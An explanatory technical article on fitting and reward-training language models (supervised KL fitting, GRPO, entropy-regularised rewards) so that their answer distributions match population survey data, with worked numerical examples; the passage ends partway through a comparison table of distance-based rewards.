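# Training Language Models with Survey-Based Rewards to Match Population Answer Distributions

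## What is being matched, and how does reward training work?

Survey-based reward training adjusts a language model so that the distribution of its answers to a survey question matches a population's. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token according to the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens. If the model is asked the same multiple-choice question a thousand times, it will choose some options more often than others, as a thousand respondents would. Training uses reinforcement learning to bring the model's answer frequencies closer to the population's. The model produces outputs, a formula scores each output against survey data, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more probable.

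Researchers want models to match a population's answers for two easily confused reasons. One is to forecast survey results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, have in mind survey designers who want to pilot a questionnaire or decide which groups to over-sample before paying for real respondents. The other concerns the model's own answers to its users. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, warned that a model that over-represents some opinions could make people's beliefs more alike.

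*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls the matching aim distributional pluralism, meaning that the model's distribution over answers equals that of a given target population. The paper distinguishes this from Overton pluralism, where the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, and steerable pluralism, where it takes on a particular perspective on request. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the distributional aim as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where x is the question, y an answer, g the group, M the model and H the humans. The human side of the formula is also an estimate, because it comes from a sample of respondents. Below, "answer distribution" means the share of a population, or of a model's outputs, that falls on each option, and "target distribution" means the survey's answer distribution that training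 tries to match.

### One question and three distances

As an invented example, suppose a survey asks "How worried are you about rising prices?", with the options A (not at all), B (not very), C (fairly) and D (very). The survey gives (0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30) and the model gives (0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.15). The model ranks all four options correctly, so it would get full marks on a test that checks only the most common answer. But it gets the spread wrong, halving the shares of A, B and D and adding the difference to C.

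Total variation distance measures this error by adding up the absolute differences (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.60) and halving the sum, which gives 0.30. This means 30% of the model's probability is on the wrong option.

Unlike total variation, Wasserstein distance accounts for how far misplaced probability is from the right option. It is the smallest total of probability times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. Here C has 0.30 too much probability. Moving 0.15 one step to D contributes 0.15, moving 0.10 one step to B contributes 0.10, and moving 0.05 two steps to A contributes 0.10, for a total of 0.35 option steps. Adding the gaps between the running totals of the two distributions gives the same figure (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15). A model that answers (0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.30), swapping the population's shares for "not at all" and "fairly", also has a total variation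 distance of 0.30, but its Wasserstein distance is 0.60. The larger distance seems right because the model overestimates the share of people with no worries about prices, putting it at four in ten.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, chose Wasserstein distance for this reason. They also divided it by its largest possible value, the number of options minus one, to make questions with different numbers of options comparable. The normalized distance for the running example is 0.35 / 3, or about 0.117. A Wasserstein figure is therefore hard to interpret without its unit.

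Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), like total variation, does not depend on the order of the options. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which multiplies each option's share in one distribution by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the option's share in the other, then sums over the options. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The average of the survey and model distributions is (0.075, 0.15, 0.55, 0.225), and the JSD is the mean of their KL divergences from this average. With base-2 logarithms, the two divergences are about 0.065 and 0.068, and the JSD is about 0.067.

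Papers differ on the base of the logarithm, and natural logarithms turn 0.067 into 0.046. They also differ on whether to take the square root of the divergence, which statisticians usually call the Jensen-Shannon distance. Durmus and colleagues report one minus the distance, while *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one minus the divergence. In base 2, the running example would score 0.74 by the first formula and 0.93 by the second, so similarity scores from different papers can't be safely compared without checking the base and the formula.

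### Three ways to read a distribution from a model

The survey's distribution comes from counting people. For the model there are at least three ways to get one, and they need not agree.

Reading option-token probabilities takes the least compute, because it needs only one pass through the model, and it has no sampling error. The researcher shows the model the question with its lettered options and records the probability of each letter as the next token. If A, B, C and D get 0.04, 0.08, 0.56 and 0.12, the other 0.20 is on tokens that aren't option letters. Dropping that 0.20 and rescaling gives the (0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.15) of the example. However, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) leaves this method out of its main tests because an option's position affects its probability, regardless of its content. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the option order for a model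 they had already trained, its similarity score on African countries absent from the training data fell from 0.881 to 0.820. These probabilities also tend to be much more concentrated on one option than human answers are. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested put 1.35% on the economy, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

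A researcher can also ask the model the same question repeatedly and record how often it gives each answer. This is the closest method to polling, but it is noisy. With 30 draws, an option whose true share is 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.09. If the model answers immediately with a single letter and the sampling settings are unaltered, the frequencies converge on the option-token probabilities. The two measures differ when the model reasons before answering, because the reasoning changes the probabilities of the answers, or when it answers in free text that must be sorted into categories.

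The last readout is the written, or "verbalized", distribution, where the model outputs text such as "A 10%, B 20%, C 40%, D 30%" and a program extracts the numbers. These numbers are the model's estimate of how a population answers. Nothing in how the model is built ties them to how often it would pick each answer itself, so it can write 40% for C and still pick C 70% of the time. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) calls this mismatch the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Training that improves one readout may leave the others unchanged, so knowing which readout was trained and which was measured matters as much as the score.

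### Where the targets come from

Most of the target distributions in this literature come from a handful of surveys. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with answer distributions for the US public as a whole and for 60 demographic groups. Where Pew supplies weights to correct for who did and did not take part, the targets use them. Refusals are handled separately and left out of the distance. Researchers who use OpinionQA may use only part of it. Suh and colleagues, for example, test on a version with about 500 questions, chosen because groups disagree on them.

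GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus and colleagues, covers countries beyond the United States. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each country, the targets are the shares of people answering a question who chose each option. The World Values Survey, a long-running international research project on people's values and beliefs, covered 66 countries and more than 80,000 respondents in its 2017–2022 wave. Researchers also use the survey directly. Cao and colleagues prepared their own version of it, in which a typical entry asks how interested someone from Andorra is in politics. The target percentages, from "very" to "not at all", are 15.16%, 29.02%, 28.31% and 27.51%, so it wouldn't make sense to predict a single answer.

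Santurkar and colleagues said in 2023 that they meant OpinionQA as a probe, not as a benchmark to optimise indiscriminately. They noted that exactly matching the opinions of the US public may not be desirable. Much of the later work optimises towards this kind of data. Whether that is a mistake depends largely on whether the goal is to forecast opinions or to build a model that speaks to the public.

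### Fitting the distribution directly

Training can match a model to a survey without rewards. The survey gives four target probabilities, and the model has four option-token probabilities. Supervised fitting moves the model's probabilities towards the survey's, and this works rather well.

Suh and colleagues are the main example. Their prompt names a group and asks a survey question, and their loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is the forward KL divergence:

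KL(survey ‖ model) = Σ survey share × log(survey share / model share)

For the running example, this is about 0.19 with natural logarithms. "Forward" means that the survey's shares are the weights, so the loss is severe when the model gives very little probability to an option that many people chose. If the model had given D a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.15, that option alone would contribute 0.30 × log(30), or about 1.02. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for each option letter is the model's share minus the survey's, here (−0.05, −0.10, +0.30, −0.15). Each training step moves against the slope, so a single example gives a direction and a size of change for every option. C goes down, and the other three go up in proportion to their shortfall. The slope is zero when the distributions agree.

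Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each made up of a subpopulation and its answer distribution. The training set is 3,229 questions from Pew panels. The other 133 questions come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and are used only for testing. They trained four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and measured Wasserstein distance on questions not used in training.

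| Mean Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, no training | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| After fitting on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

An even split over the options scores 0.178, and the smallest model started out barely better than that. Two samples drawn from the human respondents differ by 0.031, which is about the smallest gap a model could be expected to reach. The paper reports a reduction of up to 46% in the gap to human answers. The reduction is 32% to 40%, still large, when each trained model is compared with its own best prompt in the table. The trained models remain about three times as far from the human answers as a second human sample would be.

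In side experiments, training on only the most common answer did much worse than training on the full distribution. Replacing the KL loss with a Wasserstein loss made little difference to the final Wasserstein distance, at least for Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA, and KL was kept because it doesn't require the options to be ordered. The gains carried over to groups left out of the training data.

Cao and colleagues used the same loss to match the answers of whole countries. They trained seven models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on World Values Survey questions from 46 countries, then tested them on other questions and other countries. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, one minus JSD rose from 0.613 to 0.823 on average. Scores were lower on new questions (about 0.78) than on new countries (about 0.88). When they replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.786, so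 most of the improvement came from learning how people in general answer such questions, and only a small part from anything specific to the country named. The predictions also varied less from country to country than the real answers do.

Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, ask why a researcher with a few thousand responses to a question should fit a model to them rather than use the responses directly. Their baseline treats the small sample as the prediction and the full survey as the truth. Over five surveys, the sample had a mean Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full survey. Ordinary fitting of a 4-billion-parameter model reduced this only to 0.121.

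The remedy adds a second stage. The first stage fits each group's distribution using reverse KL divergence, which weights each answer by the share the model gives it. The second stage compares pairs of groups that differ in one attribute, such as rural and urban, estimates from many such pairs how that attribute shifts the answers, and trains the model to reproduce the shift. Predictions for small groups, whose own samples are mostly noise, can then draw on data from large ones. The distance fell to 0.106, and the method needs an estimated 53% to 69% less real data for the same accuracy. The theory assumes that background attributes are independent, which they are not, though the method seems to work in practice anyway. The tests cover only structured questions with discrete options.

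### What a reward can do that fitting cannot easily do

Supervised fitting needs the probability of each option letter right after the prompt. If the model first writes a paragraph about who tends to worry about prices, its probability of answering C becomes an average over every paragraph it might have written, and there are too many to enumerate. The model could be trained to imitate good paragraphs, but surveys do not record respondents' reasoning, let alone a demographer's reasoning about them. Reward training avoids these problems by scoring the final output and reinforcing the text that led to high scores.

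When a model writes its distribution as text, a program has to extract the percentages before it can compute a distance, and gradients can't pass through the text parser. The model can still be trained by imitation on a string such as "C 40%", but the usual token-by-token loss doesn't account for 39 being closer to 40 than 90 is. Reward training can use the distance directly, because a reward can be any number that a program can compute from the text.

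For the same reason, one reward can combine several aims. Besides the term for closeness to the survey, a designer might add one for output in the required format and another for a correct intermediate result, though these extra terms may not help.

Supervised fitting gets a correction for every option from one pass through the model. A reward is only one number for a whole output, so training has to use many rewards to estimate how to adjust the model. When the goal is just to predict option shares with no reasoning in between, direct fitting looks like the sensible default, and a reward method should have to outperform it.

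### One step of GRPO

The most important procedure here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, where it raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. That experiment did not involve surveys, but GRPO can use rewards from any source.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible output. A rollout is one complete output from the policy, including any reasoning. The reward is the rollout's score, and the advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the rollout's probability. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO avoids the second network by sampling several rollouts for the same prompt and using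 their average reward as the estimate.

Suppose the prompt asks the policy to write out a distribution of answers to the prices question. The reward is one minus the total variation distance between that distribution and the survey distribution, (0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30). The policy produces four rollouts.

| Rollout | Written distribution (A, B, C, D) | Distance | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
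| 1 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.112. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of rollouts 2 and 3 more probable and those of rollouts 1 and 4 less probable. Rollout 3 is just an even split, which isn't a good answer, but the update still favours it because its reward is above the mean.

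Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as *FIPO* (2026) emphasises. If rollout 4 opened with three sensible sentences about household budgets but then gave poor numbers, training would make the sensible sentences less likely too. Over many rollouts these errors should average out, since good sentences will more often precede good numbers. The original formula also averages over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a long rollout has less weight than one in a short rollout.

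Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences in reward count as much as large ones. If the four rewards had been 0.745, 0.765, 0.755 and 0.735, the advantages would be exactly the same as in the table, although the four answers would be almost equally good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards questions whose rewards vary little. When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that step. Multiplying the whole reward by ten also leaves the advantages unchanged, so if a reward has several terms, only their relative sizes matter.

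Two methods keep the policy from changing too much at once. The first, clipping, compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy produced the rollout, and stops rewarding change once the ratio between them passes a set limit. With a limit of 20%, if a token in rollout 2 started at 0.50, this batch stops pushing its probability up once it reaches 0.60. Clipping matters only when training takes several steps on the same rollouts, so it had no effect for Shao and colleagues, who took one step per batch.

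The second device is a KL penalty, which compares the policy with a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Unlike the KL loss of supervised fitting, which compares the model with the survey, the penalty doesn't use the survey. For each token, it equals r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. If the reference gives a token 0.20 and the policy now gives it 0.40, r is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1, or about 0.19. If the two agree, it is zero. Shao and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 0.04, which reduces it to about 0.008 in this example. That is small next to advantages of around one, but it grows as the policy drifts from the reference. *AgentMath* (2025), also on mathematics, drops the penalty to let the model explore more freely.

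The penalty favours the distribution the model started with, which in the running example puts 0.70 on C. On survey questions, unlike in arithmetic, a strong penalty would therefore work against matching the survey target. Without a penalty, only the reward constrains the policy, so the policy follows the reward even if it is badly chosen.

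## What does a model learn when each answer is rewarded on its own?

The simplest way to turn a survey into a reward is to score each of the model's answers by the share of people who gave it. In the running example, where the survey's shares for A to D are (0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30), the model would receive a reward of 0.40 whenever it answered C and 0.10 whenever it answered A. This pulls the model towards C, the most popular answer, rather than towards the population's distribution.

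### Why the commonest option wins

If π is the model's share on each option and p is the survey's, the expected reward is Σ π × p, summed over the options. A model that samples exactly like the population gets 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.40² + 0.30² = 0.30. A model that always answers C gets 0.40, which is the maximum because the expected reward is a weighted average of the four survey shares and can't exceed the largest one. Researchers call this concentration on the most common option mode collapse. The untrained model in the example, which puts 0.70 on C, gets 0.35, already more than a model that matches the population exactly.

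Training would pull even a model that started with a perfect match away from it. In policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, the average push on an option's raw score is the model's share on that option times the difference between the option's reward and the mean reward (leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation). At a perfect match, the mean reward is 0.30 and the pushes for A through D are (−0.02, −0.02, +0.04, 0), so C goes up while A and B go down. As C grows, the mean reward rises above 0.30 and D starts to fall too. The process stops when the model answers C in every rollout, because all advantages are then zero. After that, the reward can't bring the other options back, because the model no longer samples them.

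A small majority can be enough to make a model give only one answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that only maximises reward gives the first answer every time.

### Scoring against one respondent at a time

An exact-match reward uses individual records. The trainer draws a respondent at random and gives the model a reward of 1 if its answer matches the respondent's and 0 otherwise. Because 40% of respondents chose C and 10% chose A, answering C earns 0.40 on average and answering A earns 0.10. These averages equal the survey-share rewards, so the optimum is the same, but the exact-match reward is noisier because each C answer earns either 1 or 0 instead of always earning 0.40.

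Removing that noise can help training. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a comparison on ProtoQA, a dataset with about 100 survey answers per question. The model lists ten answers, and its score is the share of respondents whose answer is on the list. Averaging the advantages over all of a question's respondents, instead of using one respondent, raised the score from roughly 42% to 44%. However, a list of ten has room for minority answers, so this task hides the collapse that would be visible if the model gave only one answer.

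Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the two rewards don't train the model in quite the same way. If the trainer compares all eight rollouts in a group with the same respondent, a lone match gets an advantage of 2.65, while seven matches get only 0.38 each. Rare answers are therefore reinforced more strongly when they match, but this isn't enough to correct a collapsed model. Suppose the model nearly always says C and one rollout in a group says D. The D rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 if the respondent said D (30% of the time) and −2.65 if the respondent said C (40%), so its average advantage is negative. If the respondent gave any other answer, all eight rollouts score zero and the group doesn't change the model.

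*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports GRPO runs with both kinds of reward on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 9B. The first reward was 1 for an exact match and otherwise a penalty that depended on the size of the error. Accuracy barely changed, from 38.4% before training to 38.6% after. The paper attributes this to demographically identical people giving different answers, which leaves the update without a stable direction. But the algebra above shows that an exact-match reward does give the update a direction on average, so the noise must have outweighed it, or perhaps the penalty for near misses pushed the update in a different direction.

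The second reward was the share of respondents from the same country who gave the same answer as the model. Accuracy rose to 47.5% and the mean Wasserstein distance fell to 0.84, but the variation in the model's answers collapsed, which those two metrics did not reveal.

### Does it help to know more about the respondent?

It does, up to a point. Suppose, again as an invented example, that half of the people in the prices survey rent their homes and half own them. Renters choose answers A to D with probabilities (0.05, 0.10, 0.35, 0.50) and owners with probabilities (0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.10), which average to the survey's shares. If the prompt states the respondent's group, the best policy under an exact-match reward is to answer D for every renter and C for every owner. This policy earns 0.475 on average, while sampling from each group's distribution earns 0.355.

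The model's answers over the whole population are now half C and half D. Their total variation distance from the survey is 0.30, compared with 0.60 for a model that always answers C. More detail in the prompt (age, income, earlier answers) would split the population further and bring the model's totals closer to the survey's. If the prompt completely determined each person's answer, the most common answer for that prompt would be everyone's answer, and accuracy would no longer conflict with matching the population. Survey data never determines answers completely, so the reward still teaches the model to always give the most likely answer, which hides the remaining uncertainty about each respondent.

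*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) accordingly balances accuracy on single responses against a match to whole groups.

### One model per person

In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) train a separate model for each person or party. An exact-match reward makes sense for a single person because that person normally has one recorded answer per question.

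They used three political datasets:

- *smartvote*, a Swiss questionnaire for voters and candidates: 18 candidates in the 2023 national elections, three from each of six parties, with 48 training and 12 test questions and the answers reduced to Yes or No.
- Wahl-O-Mat, its German counterpart: six parties, with 646 to 760 training questions each and 30 test questions from a different questionnaire, EU&I. The answers are Yes, Neutral or No.
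- The American National Election Studies (ANES) of 2020: 21 respondents, three for each point on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, with 67 training and 12 test questions. The answers are again Yes, Neutral or No.

The model writes a short rationale and then an answer. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the recorded one, plus smaller terms for format and length. The prompt names only the country, so the model can learn the person's views only through training. Berdoz and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on arguments that end in the person's actual answers, GRPO alone, and SFT followed by GRPO. A larger model wrote the arguments for the Swiss and American data. GRPO used eight rollouts per group and no KL penalty.

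The paper's main score is macro-F1. For each answer category, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the categories equally, so a model that never answers Neutral gets a much lower score even if Neutral is rare.

| Macro-F1 (%) | SFT | GRPO | SFT + GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *smartvote*, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.44 | 55.14 | 66.88 |
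| *smartvote*, Qwen3 8B | 61.08 | 60.64 | 65.11 |
| *smartvote*, Magistral 24B | 67.63 | 60.56 | 70.73 |
| Wahl-O-Mat, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.95 | 37.29 | 52.53 |
| Wahl-O-Mat, Qwen3 8B | 42.91 | 31.42 | 49.38 |
| Wahl-O-Mat, Magistral 24B | 51.86 | 51.00 | 53.21 |
| ANES, Llama 3.1 8B | 42.77 | 34.55 | 40.66 |
| ANES, Qwen3 8B | 35.14 | 31.47 | 38.44 |
| ANES, Magistral 24B | 39.15 | 43.79 | 45.43 |

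SFT followed by GRPO beats SFT alone in eight of nine cases, while GRPO alone loses to SFT in eight of nine. The reward seems to refine what the model has learned by imitation, and works much less well without that training. On the German test questions, a program that always gave each party's most common answer would be right about 62% of the time, based on the paper's answer counts. Llama reached 60.6% after GRPO alone and 75.1% after both stages.

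The exception is Llama on ANES, where SFT alone scored 42.77 and the combination scored 40.66. In plain accuracy, the combination was slightly ahead, at 59.2% against 58.8%, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. So the combination was right about as often as SFT alone, but its correct answers were spread less evenly across Yes, Neutral and No. A drift towards the more common answers would produce this pattern, though other explanations are possible.

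These differences call for some caution because the significance tests use eight rounds of sampling from the same trained models, so they don't account for variation between training runs or in the choice of people. Each person also has only 12 test questions, so one answer changes that person's accuracy by more than eight percentage points. Prompting also comes closer to training than the table suggests. Magistral got 71.4% accuracy on *smartvote* when simply shown the candidate's other answers, against 73.9% after both training stages.

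Neutral answers were the hardest to predict. For Llama on ANES, the models correctly predicted a smaller share of Neutral answers than of Yes or No answers, and they did worse on respondents who chose Neutral often (the correlation between how often a respondent chose Neutral and accuracy was −0.68). When Berdoz and colleagues left out the Neutral cases, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 71.4%. Neutral was hard to predict partly because the category was so broad. To reduce varied questions to three answers, they coded middle options such as "about half the time" as Neutral, along with real indifference and unwillingness to say. A different coding with fewer Neutrals raised macro-F1 from about 41 to 45.

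The models also predicted left-wing candidates on *smartvote* better than those of the centre and right. To test whether the base model's leanings caused this, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every answer and trained again, which in effect turned right-wing candidates into left-wing ones. The right-wing candidates' scores improved but stayed below the left-wing candidates' original scores. The researchers suggest that left-wing profiles may be easier to learn, though 18 candidates seems a small sample for that conclusion. Slanted arguments in the SFT stage, whether progressive or conservative, lowered scores for the opposing side without reliably helping the favoured side.

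None of this tests whether a model matches a population. The 21 Americans are spread evenly over the ideological scale, unlike the American public, and Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that training one model per person for a representative sample would cost too much. An electorate assembled from such models might also be too moderate. On a political map of the Swiss candidates, the models of both left-wing and right-wing candidates were shifted toward the center relative to the candidates themselves.

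### Adding entropy

Collapse happens because the expected reward is a plain weighted average of fixed numbers. To stop it, the objective needs a term that depends on how spread out the answers are. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π log π, is such a term. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer and largest when it divides its answers evenly. If the reward is the logarithm of the survey share, and entropy has a weight of exactly 1, the objective becomes

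Σ π log p + H(π) = −Σ π log(π / p) = −KL(π ‖ p)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective reaches its maximum of zero when the model's answer distribution equals the survey's. In the running example, with natural logarithms, always answering C scores −0.92, the untrained model scores −0.18 and a perfect match scores 0, so the objective now ranks the three correctly.

This is the reverse KL divergence. Supervised fitting usually uses the forward KL divergence, but both have the same optimum. If nobody in the sample chose an option, the log of its share is minus infinity, so in practice the designer has to set a small minimum share for each option.

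The objective gives each answer a reward of log p − log π, where p is the answer's share in the survey and π is its share in the model's output. For the untrained model, the reward for C is log(0.40 / 0.70), or −0.56. The model gives each of the other three options half as often as survey respondents do, so the reward for each is log 2, or +0.69. When the shares match, every reward is zero and the model stops changing. Unlike a reward in a fixed table, the reward for an answer falls as the model gives that answer more often.

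*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different correction, which divides the reward by the model's current probability for the outcome. With survey shares as rewards, the corrected reward would be 2 for A, B and D, and 0.57 for C. If the trainer treats the divisor as a constant when computing the update, the average update matches that of forward-KL fitting, so the optimum of this method is also the survey distribution.

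### When the weight is wrong

For a log-share reward, an entropy weight of τ gives shares proportional to p raised to the power 1/τ, so a weight of 1 gives p itself. This follows from a general formula in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) for the optimum of a reward with a KL penalty of any weight, which also covers entropy when the reference distribution is uniform.

| Entropy weight | A | B | C | D |
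|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The model's distribution is flatter than the survey's if the entropy weight is too large, and sharper if it is too small. A baseline in *Sample What You Say* (2026) uses an entropy coefficient of 0.01, far smaller than any weight in the table, though it adds the bonus to a reward for valid output and has no survey term. With a log-share reward, 0.01 would leave D with less than a trillionth of the answers. Rewarding plain survey shares instead of their logarithms, with an entropy weight of 1, leads to (0.21, 0.24, 0.29, 0.26), which is nearly an even split.

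In GRPO, it is easy to get the entropy weight wrong. If the entropy term is part of the reward, dividing by the standard deviation rescales both terms equally. If the trainer adds the entropy term to the loss separately, the division rescales only the survey term, by a different amount for each question, so an entropy weight set to 1 is no longer 1 relative to the survey term.

The usual KL penalty equals the entropy term plus a bonus for answers that the reference model already favoured, so it can't replace the entropy term. At weight 1, the optimum is proportional to the reference share times the survey share, which gives (0.01, 0.06, 0.80, 0.13) for the running example. Training would therefore raise C from 0.70 to 0.80, when it should fall to 0.40. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalty keeps every option above zero as long as the reference does, but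 this is a much weaker guarantee than matching the survey.

Xiao and colleagues identified this bias in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chat models on people's preferences. RLHF first fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses. Under the usual assumption, the share of people who prefer a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the reward is the log of that share plus a constant. They showed that for the trained model to reproduce those shares, the term added to the reward has to be −log π, where π is the model's probability of giving the response, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over the model's responses, this term is the entropy with weight 1. They call the method preference-matching RLHF.

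Training with an entropy term at first worked badly on free text. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 with ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, and readable text normally scores low. The entropy term encourages the model to spread probability over all possible strings of tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The fix was to apply the term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. With this change, the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. These figures don't measure how closely either model matches people's preferences. A survey question with four options avoids the gibberish problem, at least when the model answers with a single letter.

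If the model reasons before answering, the entropy bonus has to be computed over the answers, not the whole text. Otherwise the model can earn the bonus by varying the wording of its reasoning while always answering C. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) treats training as a game between the policy and a target distribution over final answers, and proves that solving the game also solves the original problem. For a fixed target, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to its reference probability times the target share of its answer. This is a more general form of the bias described above.

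One of their variants, "targeted exploration", rewards an answer with the log of its target share minus the log of its frequency among the current rollouts. With a survey as the target, this is the entropy remedy with π estimated from the group of rollouts. Their language-model experiments rewarded agreement between answers to school mathematics and trivia questions, so they don't show how well the survey version would work.

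### Is matching a distribution necessary?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, found that moral questions did not require an algorithm that matches a distribution. They had expected the opposite, because such questions allow several defensible answers. Their task was MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with expert-written checklists for grading the reasoning. A small judge model, trained to imitate GPT-5's grading, supplied the reward. They compared four algorithms that maximise reward with FlowRL, which is designed to produce responses in proportion to the exponential of their reward.

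On the main set of dilemmas, DAPO, a reward-maximising relative of GRPO, scored 0.67 and 0.69 with the two base models, while FlowRL scored 0.60 and 0.61. DAPO also did better on a second set, which tests reasoning within particular ethical theories. Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment doesn't inherently require algorithms that preserve diversity. But FlowRL beat PPO and plain GRPO in every comparison, so the type of algorithm alone doesn't determine the ranking. In the six cases they plotted, Zhang and colleagues also found that high-scoring moral responses resembled one another more than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems did. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Six sampled responses from three algorithms gave much the same advice, which was to publish an honest review and speak to the brand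 privately.

This is decent evidence that a model can learn to write good moral advice without matching any distribution, but it has little bearing on surveys. The checklist rewards each response for the considerations it covers, so a model that repeats one excellent response eight times loses nothing. The experiment has no population and no target share for any answer. Advice that never recommends taking the deal could still get full marks from the checklist, even if 30% of people surveyed said the blogger should take it. FlowRL didn't aim to match people's answers either, because its target came from the judge's scores. If the reward were the log of each answer's survey share and the scale factor were 1, its target would be the survey distribution.

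## How is a distribution that the model writes down scored?

The simplest reward for a written distribution is one minus its distance from the survey's distribution. The GRPO example above used this reward with total variation as the distance.

This reward avoids the collapse caused by rewarding single answers, because a written distribution contains all four shares and a program can score each rollout on its own. Training still concentrates the policy on its highest-scoring output, but that output is now the text "A 10%, B 20%, C 40%, D 30%", which the designer wants the model to write every time.

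Subtracting the group mean in GRPO doesn't change the objective. Because the mean includes the rollout's own reward, subtracting it multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts, without changing its direction. With four rollouts, the update is three-quarters as large. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts, but for any one question the best text is still the one whose distribution is closest to the survey's.

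### Which distance?

Total variation, JSD, Wasserstein distance and squared error all reach zero only when the written distribution equals the survey's. The choice between them matters because models don't learn perfectly, and the distance determines which imperfect forecasts get a higher reward. The table gives the reward for five invented forecasts of the prices question. Squared error here is half the sum of the squared differences between shares, and Wasserstein distance is divided by three, so that both run from 0 to 1.

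| Written distribution (A, B, C, D) | Total variation | JSD (base 2) | Wasserstein | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.15 (running example) | 0.700 | 0.933 | 0.883 | 0.938 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 (even split) | 0.800 | 0.960 | 0.867 | 0.975 |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.20, 0.30 (B and C swapped) | 0.800 | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.960 |
| 0.25, 0.20, 0.40, 0.15 (15 points moved from D to A) | 0.850 | 0.958 | 0.850 | 0.978 |
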